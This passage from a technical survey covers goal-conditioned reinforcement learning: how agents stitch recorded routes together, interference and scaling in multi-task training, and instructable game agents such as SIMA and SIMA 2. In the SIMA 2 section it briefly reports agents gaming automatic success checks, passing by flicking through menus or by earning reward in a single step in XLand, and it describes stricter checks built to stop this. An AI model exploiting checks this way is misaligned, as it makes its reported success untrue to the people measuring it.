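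Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, note that researchers use "stitching" for several abilities, including finding a rare short route among common long ones and improving on the policies that produced the data. They study the ability to connect a start and a goal that never appear together in one recorded route, and treat it as a form of combinatorial generalization, like understanding a new combination of known words.

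### Why imitation carries no guarantee on new pairs

The simplest way to learn from recorded routes is imitation. For a recorded step, the learner sets the goal to a later state on the same route and trains the policy to repeat the recorded action for that goal. This relabels goals within one route, as hindsight experience replay does, but without a value function.

To define the problem, suppose two people made the robot's recordings in equal numbers. One always drove it from the hall through the kitchen to the garden (D), and the other from the study (E) through the kitchen to the garage. Each person h follows a policy β_h, and the recordings don't identify the person. Imitating all of them together, without a goal input, gives a mixed policy:

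β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) p(h | s)

Here p(h | s) is the share of visits to state s that person h made. The mixed policy visits each state as often as the recordings do, once later visits are discounted. But in the kitchen it turns towards the garage half the time, even when it came from the hall.

The definition by Ghugare and colleagues compares the agent's performance on the pairs that the mixed policy produces with its performance on the pairs that individual people produced:

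gap = E[f(s, g) : s from β, g from β after s] − E[f(s, g) : s from β_h, g from β_h after s]

In this formula, f(s, g) is the agent's success rate, and the second average also runs over the people h. A goal "after s" is a random future state, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t on the state t steps ahead. A gap close to zero means the agent handles joined routes as well as recorded ones, while a large negative gap means it handles them much worse.

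In the example, no recording contains the hall followed by the garage, so the pair has probability zero in training. Half the time, the mixed policy reaches the garage two steps after leaving the hall. If it then stays there, the garage's weight among the goals is (1 − γ)(γ² + γ³ + ...)/2 = γ²/2, or about 0.4 for γ = 0.9. More recordings of the same two people would still leave the pair's training probability at zero. Supervised learning guarantees good predictions only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover this trip.

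An agent can still complete an unseen trip by luck. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten transformers on a five-state graph with two recorded routes, and three of them completed the unseen trip. All ten had learned shortcuts that fitted the training data. The three successful networks always took the same action at the start, whatever the goal, while the other seven always took the same action for the goal, wherever they were. When the researchers changed the recordings so that the best action at the start depended on the goal, all ten networks failed. The three successes had come from ignoring the goal input, the same fault that made robots fetch the wrong objects in earlier examples.

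### How bootstrapping joins two routes

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains values by bootstrapping, can find the missing trip. Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the garage and γ is 0.9. The agent learns from the recorded step out of the kitchen that turning towards the garage has value 1. With the garage as the goal, the step from the hall to the kitchen earns no reward, but it leads to a state whose best action has value 1, so the step's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent now has a reason to go to the kitchen, although nobody demonstrated the whole trip.

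Monte Carlo learning instead trains the value on the return that followed in the same run. Every run from the hall ended in the garden, so the return for reaching the garage was always zero, and it would stay zero with more runs of the same kind.

The TD calculation relies on both routes passing through the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, object that paths rarely meet exactly in realistic tasks. Paths are less likely to cross when states have more dimensions. If two recordings pass through slightly different points in the kitchen, the value can carry over only if the network treats those points as similar.

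### Swapping goals between routes

Imitation learning can produce this effect by relabelling goals across routes, which Ghugare and colleagues call temporal data augmentation. They group all recorded states into clusters of nearby states. During training, the learner draws a step and a later goal from the same route, for example the step out of the hall with the kitchen as the goal. Half the time, it then picks another state from the kitchen's cluster, perhaps from the other person's recording, and replaces the goal with a state that came later in that recording. If the new goal is the garage, the policy learns to leave the hall for the kitchen when its goal is the garage.

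Each replacement makes only one join, so trips made of many short pieces may still be missing. The method also needs a measure of how close states are, and straight-line distance can put points on opposite sides of a wall in the same cluster. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note that goal relabelling can select unreachable goals. They instead give the policy an extra input, an estimate of the best achievable chance of reaching the goal, and report higher success rates than with relabelling in the same mazes.

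Before testing their method, Ghugare and colleagues examined D4RL, a standard set of maze data that researchers had used to test stitching. Most of its test pairs of start and goal also appeared in training, so a high score didn't require joining pieces of routes. They therefore recorded new data in which each policy stayed in its own region, with only a small overlap between regions, and tested on trips from one region to another.

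Two imitation methods, one using a transformer and the other a simpler network, struggled on the new tests. Relabelling across routes improved the simpler network in five of six mazes. It also helped when the agent saw the maze only as an image, even though the clusters were based on plain differences between images. Across all ten tasks, relabelling improved results by up to a factor of 2.5.

In the three mazes where the agent steers a ball, Ghugare and colleagues trained the transformer on 10 million steps of the same kind of data, ten times the original amount, but it improved little on new start and goal pairs. Adding layers to the network made no difference. In both cases the transformer did worse than one trained with relabelled goals.

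### Is temporal-difference learning necessary?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues asked whether agents could learn to join routes without bootstrapping. Their agents had to carry boxes to target positions on a small grid, and learned by trial and error instead of from fixed recordings. The researchers distinguished two kinds of stitching:

- In *exact stitching*, training includes a route from the start to some waypoint and another from that same waypoint to the goal. The experimenters divided the board into quarters and trained agents to move all the boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. The test was to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter.
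- In *generalized stitching*, no single waypoint connects to both the start and the goal in training. Here some boxes were already on their targets at the start of every training episode, but none were in the test.

They compared three algorithms. DQN learns action values, C-learning trains a classifier to recognize likely future states, and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns to match states with the futures that followed them. DQN and C-learning each have a TD and a Monte Carlo version. The "gap" in the table is the difference between training and test success.

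| Method | Learning | Exact stitching, one box | Generalized stitching, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | TD | Near-perfect | Almost no gap |
| DQN | Monte Carlo | Not tested | Low success |
| C-learning | TD | Not tested | Fairly small gap |
| C-learning | Monte Carlo | Large gap | Fairly small gap |
| CRL | Monte Carlo | Large gap | Fairly small gap |

Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the low success of Monte Carlo DQN to poor exploration.

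In the exact test, TD learning had a clear advantage only with few boxes. DQN's success rate fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. A safe plan would move every box to an adjacent quarter before moving any to the diagonal one, but agents sometimes took one box to the diagonal quarter early, which left the boxes spread out in a way they had never encountered in training.

Such arrangements become much more common with more boxes. On the 6 by 6 board, an efficient training run keeps every box within two adjacent quarters. With one box, every position meets this condition, but with four boxes only about 20% of arrangements do. The agent may have learned both halves of the journey and still end up in an arrangement it can't continue from.

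The generalized test avoids this problem because the agent can complete it without leaving familiar arrangements. The test also gets easier partway through. In the three-box version, training began with one box in place, so once the agent places its first box in the test, the rest is an ordinary training task. The Monte Carlo methods therefore learned to handle new start and goal pairs, but only a short part of the route was unfamiliar.

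The researchers then replaced the small value network (two layers of 256 units) with a deeper one with 1,024 units per layer. This narrowed the gap for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and they concluded that network size mattered more than the choice of method. They tested size only on generalized stitching, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger network would have solved the diagonal task with four boxes.

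This is also compatible with Ghugare's finding that extra layers didn't help. That experiment trained a policy to imitate fixed recordings and tested it only on trips that crossed between regions. The agents with boxes learned values from their own attempts, and the test of the larger networks was easier.

### Representing a distant goal like its waypoint

An imitation policy can also learn to join routes because of how it represents goals. If the network represents the garage and the kitchen similarly, a robot in the hall that is told to go to the garage will act much as if it had been told to go to the kitchen, which takes it in the right direction.

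Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, encourage such similarities with a method called BYOL-γ. The network learns to imitate and also to predict the representation of a later state on the same route from the current state and action. It looks ahead a random number of steps, averaging about 100 for γ = 0.99. Predicting only the next state worked much worse because it gave the network little information about distant places. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the method approximates successor features, the discounted totals of what a policy will encounter.

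BYOL-γ is compared with a contrastive method, which pulls together the representations of states from the same route and pushes apart those of randomly chosen states. The hall and the garage never occur on the same route, so contrastive training only pushes them apart. BYOL-γ doesn't push states apart, and the kitchen, which is on both people's routes, can link the hall and the garage.

They tested these methods on OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks with fixed training data. Its stitching datasets contain routes at most four maze cells long, while the tests require longer ones. The table gives success rates in percent for a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") and a humanoid. The last column shows results for a related method that learns its representations by temporal-difference (TD) learning.

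| Maze | Plain imitation | BYOL-γ | TD representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45 | 58 | 64 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 19 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 51 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 13 | 11 |

BYOL-γ averaged 35% across eight datasets, including some that weren't mazes, compared with 26% for plain imitation and 32% for the TD representations. The researchers tried four weights for the extra training objective and reported the best one for each environment. Plain imitation has no such weight to tune, so the comparison may slightly favour the new methods. When the ant received only images as input, BYOL-γ scored about the same as plain imitation.

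These agents still mostly failed in the large mazes, and no method reached the most distant goals in the giant mazes. Reaching one of those goals requires joining up to about eight recorded routes. When the experimenters gradually moved the goal further away, every method's success dropped once the distance exceeded four cells, the length of a training route, though BYOL-γ's dropped most slowly.

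Dividing the work between two policies, one that chose a nearby subgoal and one that pursued it, raised success in the large mazes to 29% for the ant and 21% for the humanoid. HIQL, an older method that also uses subgoals but learns values by TD, scored 67% and 28%.

### Imagining goals beyond the end of a route

Relabelling between clusters makes one join at a time. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) remove that limit with TD-Aug in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. Given a state and an action, TD-Aug's generative model produces a new goal, which is a state that the mixed policy β might reach later.

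The model learns partly from states that came later on the same route, and partly by bootstrapping. The mixed policy can reach from the hall whatever it can reach from the kitchen, because the recorded step leads from the hall to the kitchen. The model can therefore learn to generate the garage as a future state from the hall, and then anything beyond the garage, without generating each step in between. It needs no measure of distance between clusters. The imitation policy then trains on an equal mix of generated and recorded goals.

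Lawson and colleagues first tested this in OGBench mazes where the agent steers a ball. They collected the data again because many of the original recordings continued after the ball had reached its goal and was idling there. One comparison method generated extra goals without bootstrapping, so its goals stayed within reach of a single route. Another, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), learns distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

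| Ball maze | Plain imitation | Extra goals, no bootstrapping | TD-Aug | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 70% | 99% | 88% |
| Large | 26% | 28% | 97% | 89% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Teleport | 44% | 48% | 66% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 79% | 58% |

Extra goals alone raised the average by only six points, so most of TD-Aug's improvement depended on goals that crossed from one route to another. Results for the giant maze varied considerably between the three training runs.

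QRL did well in the three ordinary mazes, where its triangle rule matches how routes combine, but failed in the one that sends the agent to random exits. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a similar constraint made CRL worse in their box world. They suggest that the constraint was unnecessary there, because the shortest route between any two states is equally long in both directions.

TD-Aug was less successful with more complicated bodies and observations. With image inputs, it raised the ant's success from 45% to 84% in the medium maze, but only from 12% to 28% in the large one. HIQL averaged 69% over the two mazes, compared with 56% for TD-Aug.

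The researchers also tested stitching on tasks that involve moving objects. Each recording contained a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, but the test required several in sequence. Average success rose from 13% with plain imitation to 52% with TD-Aug. Plain imitation reached 44% when trained on longer recordings, so generating goals made up for the missing sequences. But with three cubes to arrange, TD-Aug succeeded only 31% of the time.

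### Overlap in place of direct experience

For an agent that can join routes, the most useful new recording may be one that links two regions that the existing routes don't connect, because a single link can make many new pairs reachable. Another trip within a familiar region adds little. In the earlier example of 100 locations in 50 isolated pairs, a two-way link between two of those pairs would make eight new trips possible, counting both directions, and the agent would have direct experience of only two of them.

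Overlap in the data isn't enough if the learner can't use it, as happened with the imitation policies in Ghugare's mazes. The joined route also has to keep the agent in situations it can handle. DQN's training covered both halves of the diagonal journey, but it never completed the whole journey when there were four boxes.

An agent's failure to stitch is mostly evidence of a limit on what it can reach, and tells us much less about which goal it pursues. In these tests, the start and the goal are each familiar, and only the pairing is new. In the five-state graph, the networks that failed had learned an action that led to the requested goal from another state and used it in the wrong state, which is closer to a capability failure than to pursuit of another goal.

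However, a robot that has always gone from the hall to the garden might also go to the garden when asked to go to the garage. We could at least test whether it recognizes the goal by starting it in the kitchen and asking it to go to the garage. If it gets there from the kitchen but stops or wanders when it starts in the hall, it probably lacks the route. If it goes from the hall straight to the garden every time, it has more likely collapsed onto a familiar goal.

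## Limits of model size and interference between tasks

One new recording can let an agent that joins routes make many new trips, but training on more goals can also make an agent worse at those it had already learned, an effect called *negative transfer*. An agent with very broad training might recognize every request but carry out few of them well. A larger network might prevent this, but recent findings conflict on how much it helps.

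### How two tasks pull the same weights apart

A network's gradient on a task shows how the task's loss changes as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. When several tasks share a network, training usually uses the average of their gradients. Two tasks' gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step against one task's gradient raises the other task's loss.

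Suppose a robot learns to open and close a drawer using a network with two weights. The loss gradient is (1, 0) for opening and (−0.6, 0.8) for closing, so their dot product is −0.6. Per unit of step size, a small step on opening alone would lower the opening loss by 1 and raise the closing loss by 0.6. A small step using the average gradient, (0.2, 0.4), would lower both losses by 0.2, a fifth of what each task would gain if trained alone. This conflict depends on the current weights, and a network that has learned to use its goal input can open and close the drawer equally well.

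Unequal rewards make this worse. If closing the drawer earns ten times as much reward as opening it, the errors in the estimated value of closing are about ten times as large. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for closing also becomes about ten times as long, or (−6, 8). The average of the two gradients is now (−2.5, 4), and following it makes the robot worse at opening.

| Training step | Change in opening loss | Change in closing loss |
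|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, average gradient | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Larger reward for closing, average gradient | +2.5 | −47 |
| Larger reward for closing, projected gradients | −0.32 | −32 |

*Gradient projection* removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Here it changes the gradient for opening to (0.64, 0.48) and the one for closing to (0, 8), and their average helps both tasks. But with equal rewards, projection would give an average of (0.32, 0.64), which is longer than before but has the same direction, so a larger step size would have the same effect. *Reward normalization* rescales each task's rewards to a similar range, which restores the first row of the table.

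*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which gradient projection did not significantly outperform well-regularized baselines.

### Too few weights, or weights that stop learning

Tasks can also interfere with each other when a network is too small. In the corridor with two doors, two numbers per square were enough to give the value of every goal. If a third door opens into another long room beside square 2, the rank of the table rises to three. A network with only two numbers per square can't represent the values for all three rooms exactly, and fitting the third may make its values for the first two less accurate.

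A network can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. In reinforcement learning, the correct values change as the policy improves, so the network has to keep revising what it has learned. To detect this loss, researchers often look for *dormant neurons*, units that are inactive for almost every input. These units contribute little to the output and may be hard to reactivate.

*Distillation* avoids much of the instability by training a specialist for each task and then training one network to imitate them all. Training the specialists takes more compute as tasks are added, and the final network still needs enough capacity for every task. XLand instead used distillation to pass skills from one generation of agents to the next.

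### A plain network and specialized ones

McLean and colleagues tested whether networks specialized for many tasks worked better because of their design or just because they were larger. They used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm performs tasks such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. They widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had about as many parameters as each specialized one. On sets of 10 and 50 tasks, the plain network matched or outperformed the specialized designs, and widening it further brought smaller gains.

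Reducing the actor's width from 1,024 units to 400 or 200 made little difference to performance, but the same reduction in the critic lowered it substantially. McLean and colleagues suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to represent a value function for every task.

With 10 tasks, the share of dormant neurons rose with the size of the network and was highest at 4,096 units per layer. With 50 tasks, even the largest networks had almost no dormant neurons. The researchers conclude that large networks lose plasticity when they train on too few tasks.

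That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the networks weren't trained on new tasks afterwards. The largest networks also did best on the original 10 tasks, so their inactive units may have been spare capacity. Each task had two million steps of experience, so training on 50 tasks also involved five times as many steps as training on 10.

Dormancy depends on what an agent learns to predict as well as on the number of tasks. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on the same tasks. One also learned to predict its next internal state, its reward and whether the episode would end. It had far fewer dormant neurons than the other, especially in the critic.

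### Estimating values by classification

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRC, a method for training large critics on many tasks. The critic assigns probabilities p_i to 101 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, instead of estimating the return with one number. Training compares these with target probabilities q_i using the cross-entropy loss, −Σ q_i log p_i. The gradient for each of the critic's raw outputs is p_i − q_i, which lies between −1 and 1, but with squared error the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a task with large rewards can dominate training.

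The possible returns have a fixed range, so BRC also rescales each task's rewards using the largest return found so far on that task. On nine simulated humanoid tasks, this combination worked better than squared error with or without rescaling.

Two features of the critic make large networks easier to train. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network at a standard scale, and residual connections add a block's input to its output, so each block only has to learn a correction. On the humanoid tasks, a plain critic got worse as it grew, while one with these features improved. Critics trained on one task stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, but a critic trained on all nine was still improving beyond 250 million. Gradient conflicts also became less common as the networks grew, which suggests that a large enough network may not need projection.

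A higher average score can hide negative transfer. On 26 Atari games, the agent trained on all of them averaged 0.85 of the human score, versus 0.67 for agents trained on one game each, but it scored lower on 15 of the 26 games in the study's results (one of those scores appears to be a copying error). Boxing alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the rise in the average. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of this benchmark to differences in how the games look and work.

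Nauman and colleagues also tested whether varied training helps an agent learn new tasks. They pretrained a humanoid on three tasks (walking, climbing stairs and a slide task) or on those three plus standing, crawling and moving among poles. They then continued training it separately on running, clearing hurdles and navigating a maze. Final performance on these new tasks rose with the size of the critic and was better after six pretraining tasks than after three. But the experiment compared only two numbers of tasks, and if each task had a million steps, as in the main experiments, the agent pretrained on six tasks also had twice as much experience.

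In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to manipulate 85 objects. For each object, the agent's goal input was a learned list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. The researchers then tested the agent on 29 new objects, which had no embeddings of their own. It did reasonably well even when given the embedding of a random training object. When the researchers spent a total of 300 steps trying the known embeddings and kept the best one, success rose above 90%.

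Nauman and colleagues call the random-embedding test zero-shot, and the agent did handle new shapes without further training. However, it could manipulate most of the new objects with most of the old embeddings. This suggests that the same skill worked whichever object the goal input indicated, so the result is weak evidence about whether the agent could interpret a new goal.

### A ceiling at about 20 million parameters

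Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell as they added tasks and that larger networks couldn't prevent it (*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*). They used Prompt-DT, a transformer that learns from recordings to predict the next action. To identify each task, they gave the model a short excerpt from a recording of it, along with the return to aim for. The full set had 160 tasks: 50 from Meta-World, 30 involving other simulated bodies, 40 target speeds for a simulated cheetah and 40 directions for a simulated four-legged "ant".

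The researchers kept the mix and average difficulty similar as they added more tasks. The table gives normalized scores, with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Parameters | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Prompt-DT | 1.5 million | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| Large Prompt-DT | 173 million | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| M3DT | 48 to 174 million | 89.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |

The large version of Prompt-DT scored about 10 points higher than the small version on 160 tasks, but Kong and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from increasing model size beyond about 20 million parameters. Even the large version scored lower on 160 tasks than the small version did on 10 tasks.

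As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 160, the small model's average on Meta-World and the other simulated bodies fell from 70.8 to 35.5, but its average on the cheetah's speeds and the ant's directions fell only from 94.5 to 87.4. The cheetah and ant groups have 40 tasks each, but the cheetah's tasks differ only in speed and the ant's only in direction, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much the network has to learn.

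Kong and colleagues link the overall decline to gradient conflicts. As they added tasks, the average cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient fell steeply up to 40 tasks and then levelled off. But this measure can fall without any conflict. If N gradients have equal length and are all perpendicular, no task harms another, but each gradient has a similarity of 1/√N to their average. That similarity is 0.32 for 10 tasks, 0.16 for 40 and 0.08 for 160, so it also falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Part of the measured fall in similarity may therefore come from averaging over more tasks rather than from interference between them.

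### Giving different tasks different weights

M3DT, the method Kong and colleagues propose, adds a *mixture of experts*, a set of smaller networks whose outputs a router combines. Training has three stages:

1. The shared transformer trains on all tasks, but stops when gradient conflicts reach their peak.
2. The tasks are split into groups, and a separate expert trains on each group while the shared weights stay fixed.
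3. The router learns how much weight to give each expert, with everything else fixed.

With 40 experts and 160 tasks, each expert trains on an average of four tasks. The model scored 78.2, compared with 71.7 for an ordinary Prompt-DT of about the same size. Training the experts and the shared transformer together on all tasks gave only 71.9, so adding experts wasn't enough by itself. Grouping the tasks at random gave 76.7, nearly as good as grouping them by gradient similarity. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from giving each expert fewer tasks rather than from grouping similar tasks.

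Using more than 40 experts brought little further gain, partly because correct weighting became harder for the router. Kong and colleagues left held-out tasks for future work, so it is unknown whether the router would combine experts usefully for a new task or rely on one that had learned a familiar behaviour.

### Why the studies disagree

The two methods differ in several ways at once, so comparing their sizes alone can't explain why one kept improving and the other stopped.

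| | BRC | Prompt-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Collected by the agent as it learned | Fixed recordings |
| Prediction | Future return | Recorded action |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Network | Regularized critic with a small actor | Transformer |
| Task input | Learned embedding | Excerpt from a recording |

Fixed recordings probably explain part of the difference. Nauman and colleagues tested an offline version of BRC, with an added imitation objective, on 80 tasks. The online version, which collected its own experience, did nearly 20% better. As an online agent improves, it can collect experience that the recordings lack, which may give a larger network more to learn from.

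But models that learn from recordings don't all stop improving at 20 million parameters. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports that another offline sequence model improved greatly between 32 and 308 million parameters. It improved little more at 736 million, although that version trained with smaller batches. Task difficulty may also affect the limit. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance on both training and test tasks rose with model size up to a point, which came at much smaller sizes in easier environments.

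The loss is a less convincing explanation. BRC's regularized critic also improved with size when it used squared error, though not as much. Prompt-DT's squared error applies to actions instead of returns, so a task with larger rewards doesn't automatically produce larger errors.

The network's design matters within each method. BRC's plain critic performed worse as it grew. In Prompt-DT, widening only the feed-forward layers helped at first and then hurt, while widening only the attention layers hurt from the start. Nobody has trained both designs on the same data with the same objective, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement the design explains.

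The task input doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline. Kong and colleagues also tested a transformer that received a task label instead of an excerpt, and its performance declined similarly as tasks were added. The large version scored 70.7 on 160 tasks, close to Prompt-DT's 71.7.

How the tasks are related probably matters too. Nauman and colleagues found that tasks for the same robot body usually helped one another, while mixing bodies sometimes brought no benefit. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on one, four or nine tasks with the same total number of steps, and performance improved with each increase in the number of tasks. The gradients for walking and running were more alike than those for walking and crawling.

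Adding tasks can help real robots too. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a robot model on 5, 10 or 19 tasks. Each task got the same number of passes through its data, so adding tasks didn't reduce the training on the others. Average progress on the original five rose from 74% with 5 tasks to 84% with 19.

### Performance on a task the agent has never practised

Most of these studies measure only some of three different results: a high score on the training tasks, fast learning of a new task, and zero-shot success on a new task.

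| Study | Training tasks | Learning a new task | Zero-shot on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | Measured | Inferred from dormant neurons | Not measured |
| Nauman and colleagues | Measured | Measured | Measured with another task's embedding |
| Kong and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Measured | Measured | Measured |

The way an agent is told its task limits which tests are possible. McLean's agents received a list with a 1 in the position assigned to the current task and 0 everywhere else, so a new task would have had no meaningful input. An excerpt from a recording can identify a new task, but then the agent has data from that task and the test isn't zero-shot by the definition used here. A sentence can describe a new task without giving the agent any data from it.

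*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) introduced an agent called Newt and a benchmark with 200 tasks for training and another 20 for testing. According to Newt's model card, as reproduced by AlphaNeural, its developers don't expect it to handle new tasks reliably without fine-tuning.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured the size of that problem by comparing Newt, which plans using a learned model of its environment, with MR.Q, which learns similar predictions but doesn't use them to plan. Both received their tasks as language instructions and trained on 200 tasks. The researchers then tested both agents on 28 other tasks and fine-tuned them separately on each.

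| Steps of practice on each new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

These scores are normalized, so both agents did poorly before practising the new tasks. The two methods had reached similar final scores in the 200-task training comparison, so training performance alone would not have shown MR.Q's advantage on new tasks.

The agents also practiced each new task a lot during fine-tuning. If they divided their 10 million training steps evenly among the 200 training tasks, each task received 50,000 steps, a quarter of what each new task received in fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't compare different numbers of training tasks, so it can't show whether 200 gave better zero-shot results than 20 would have. An average score also doesn't show whether the agents lacked the skill for the new tasks or pursued familiar goals instead.

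## Instructable agents in commercial video games

MR.Q and Newt received their tasks as sentences, but did poorly on new tasks until they had practised them. Agents for commercial video games train on far more varied instructions, often in several worlds. Researchers can also test them in a game they did not train on, where the graphics, menus and rules are all new.

### One interface for every game

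Most commercial games don't let outside software read their internal state, so the agent has to play as a person does. It receives the screen image and a text instruction, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It gets no list of nearby objects, and the game keeps running while the agent works out what to do. Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

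In return, one network can play any such game without changes to its inputs or outputs, and some of what it learns in one game applies in others. For example, the left mouse button grabs or uses an object in most games.

Google DeepMind's first agent of this kind was SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent). In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained it on human play from five commercial games and four research environments. The games included No Man's Sky, where the player explores planets, and Goat Simulator 3, where the player controls a goat.

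Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. Their descriptions are like the relabelled goals in hindsight experience replay, because they fit what happened but didn't cause it. In other sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out.

SIMA learned by imitation to follow instructions that take up to about ten seconds to carry out, such as "go to the spaceship". It started with pretrained image and video networks but learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its training labels.

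### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

Like the robots whose scenes gave away their tasks, an agent that imitates players can learn to ignore its instructions. SIMA counters this with *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the network scores the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

final score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without it)

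Suppose a campfire is on the left and a spaceship is on the right, and players usually went to the spaceship. Without an instruction, the network scores left at 0 and right at 1.5. With the instruction "go to the campfire", it scores left at 1.0 and right at 1.2, so the agent would go left only 45% of the time. With λ = 1, the final scores are 2.0 for left and 0.9 for right, and the agent goes left 75% of the time.

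In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably better with guidance than without it. But guidance can only amplify what the network has learned, so if an unfamiliar word doesn't change the network's scores, guidance has no effect at any value of λ.

An agent can also guess the goal of some test tasks from the scene, for instance when a carrot is beside a knife and a cutting board. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore wanted tests in which several instructions were possible from the same starting point. In their research environments, many tasks included distracting objects, and the agent failed immediately if it touched one. Other tests interrupted the agent with a new goal to see whether it would switch.

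### Specialists, held-out games and an agent without language

They compared SIMA with four kinds of agent in seven environments.

| Comparison agent | Difference from SIMA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Learned to act from one game's data | SIMA did 67% better on average |
| Held-out-game agent | Never learned to act in the test game | Sometimes matched or beat the specialist |
| No-language agent | Received no instructions in training or testing | Did very poorly |
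| Agent without pretraining | Learned to process images from scratch | Did worse overall, though not clearly so in every environment |

SIMA and each specialist trained on the same recordings of the test game, so the first comparison isolates the effect of adding other games. SIMA beat the specialist in every environment, so training on other games improved performance instead of causing negative transfer. But the other games also increased the total data, so the comparison can't show whether an equal amount of extra play from the test game would have helped as much.

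The held-out-game agents show what an agent can do in a game it hasn't practised. In some cases, though, the pretrained image networks had already processed pictures from the held-out game. They had not done so for Goat Simulator 3, where the held-out-game agent did about as well as the specialist. But the specialist was a fairly weak standard there, because the researchers had little data from that game.

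Even when their scores were similar, the specialists tended to be better at actions peculiar to their game, while the held-out-game agents tended to be better at general instructions such as "go down the hill". Going down a hill in a new game is a familiar goal in a new scene so, as in XLand, a held-out game doesn't necessarily give the agent a held-out goal.

The no-language agent's success rate shows how often ordinary-looking play completes a task by accident. On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, that rate was 11%, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced players. The judges were strict with both agents and players. They failed one player for opening the starship menu before following an instruction to recharge a mining beam.

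SIMA outperformed the no-language agent, which shows that it used its instructions but not how it used them. An agent that looked up a stored routine for each familiar sentence would also have had an advantage over the no-language agent.

### Gemini at the core of SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, built around Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's pretrained language and vision models. The model writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also talk to the user and reason in words before acting.

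SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, on three kinds of gameplay data:

- *Human data* made up most of the training data. It consisted of recorded play with instructions, as for SIMA.
- *Bridge data* was a smaller set of successful examples to which Gemini Pro, a more capable model, had added reasoning and dialogue that fitted what the agent saw and did.
- *Reinforcement learning* let the agent practise tasks that each came with a starting state, an instruction and an automatic check for success.

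The researchers also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data to preserve its other abilities.

They also made the tests stricter. Many of the automatic checks read text on the screen, so an agent that flicked through every menu could pass by briefly displaying the right one. For tasks where this was a risk, the text had to stay on the screen for several seconds. Some tasks also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. To prepare the agent for this limit, the bridge data included steps at which it did nothing after completing its task. These checks address part of the problem in XLand, where an agent could count as successful after earning reward in a single step.

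In its training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA and nearly as often as experienced players. It remained weaker at combat and gathering resources.

### Minecraft, ASKA and players new to both

Bolton and colleagues ran the harder test in two games that neither agent had trained on. In Minecraft, they chose 50 types of task involving fighting, mining and crafting. SIMA 1 completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

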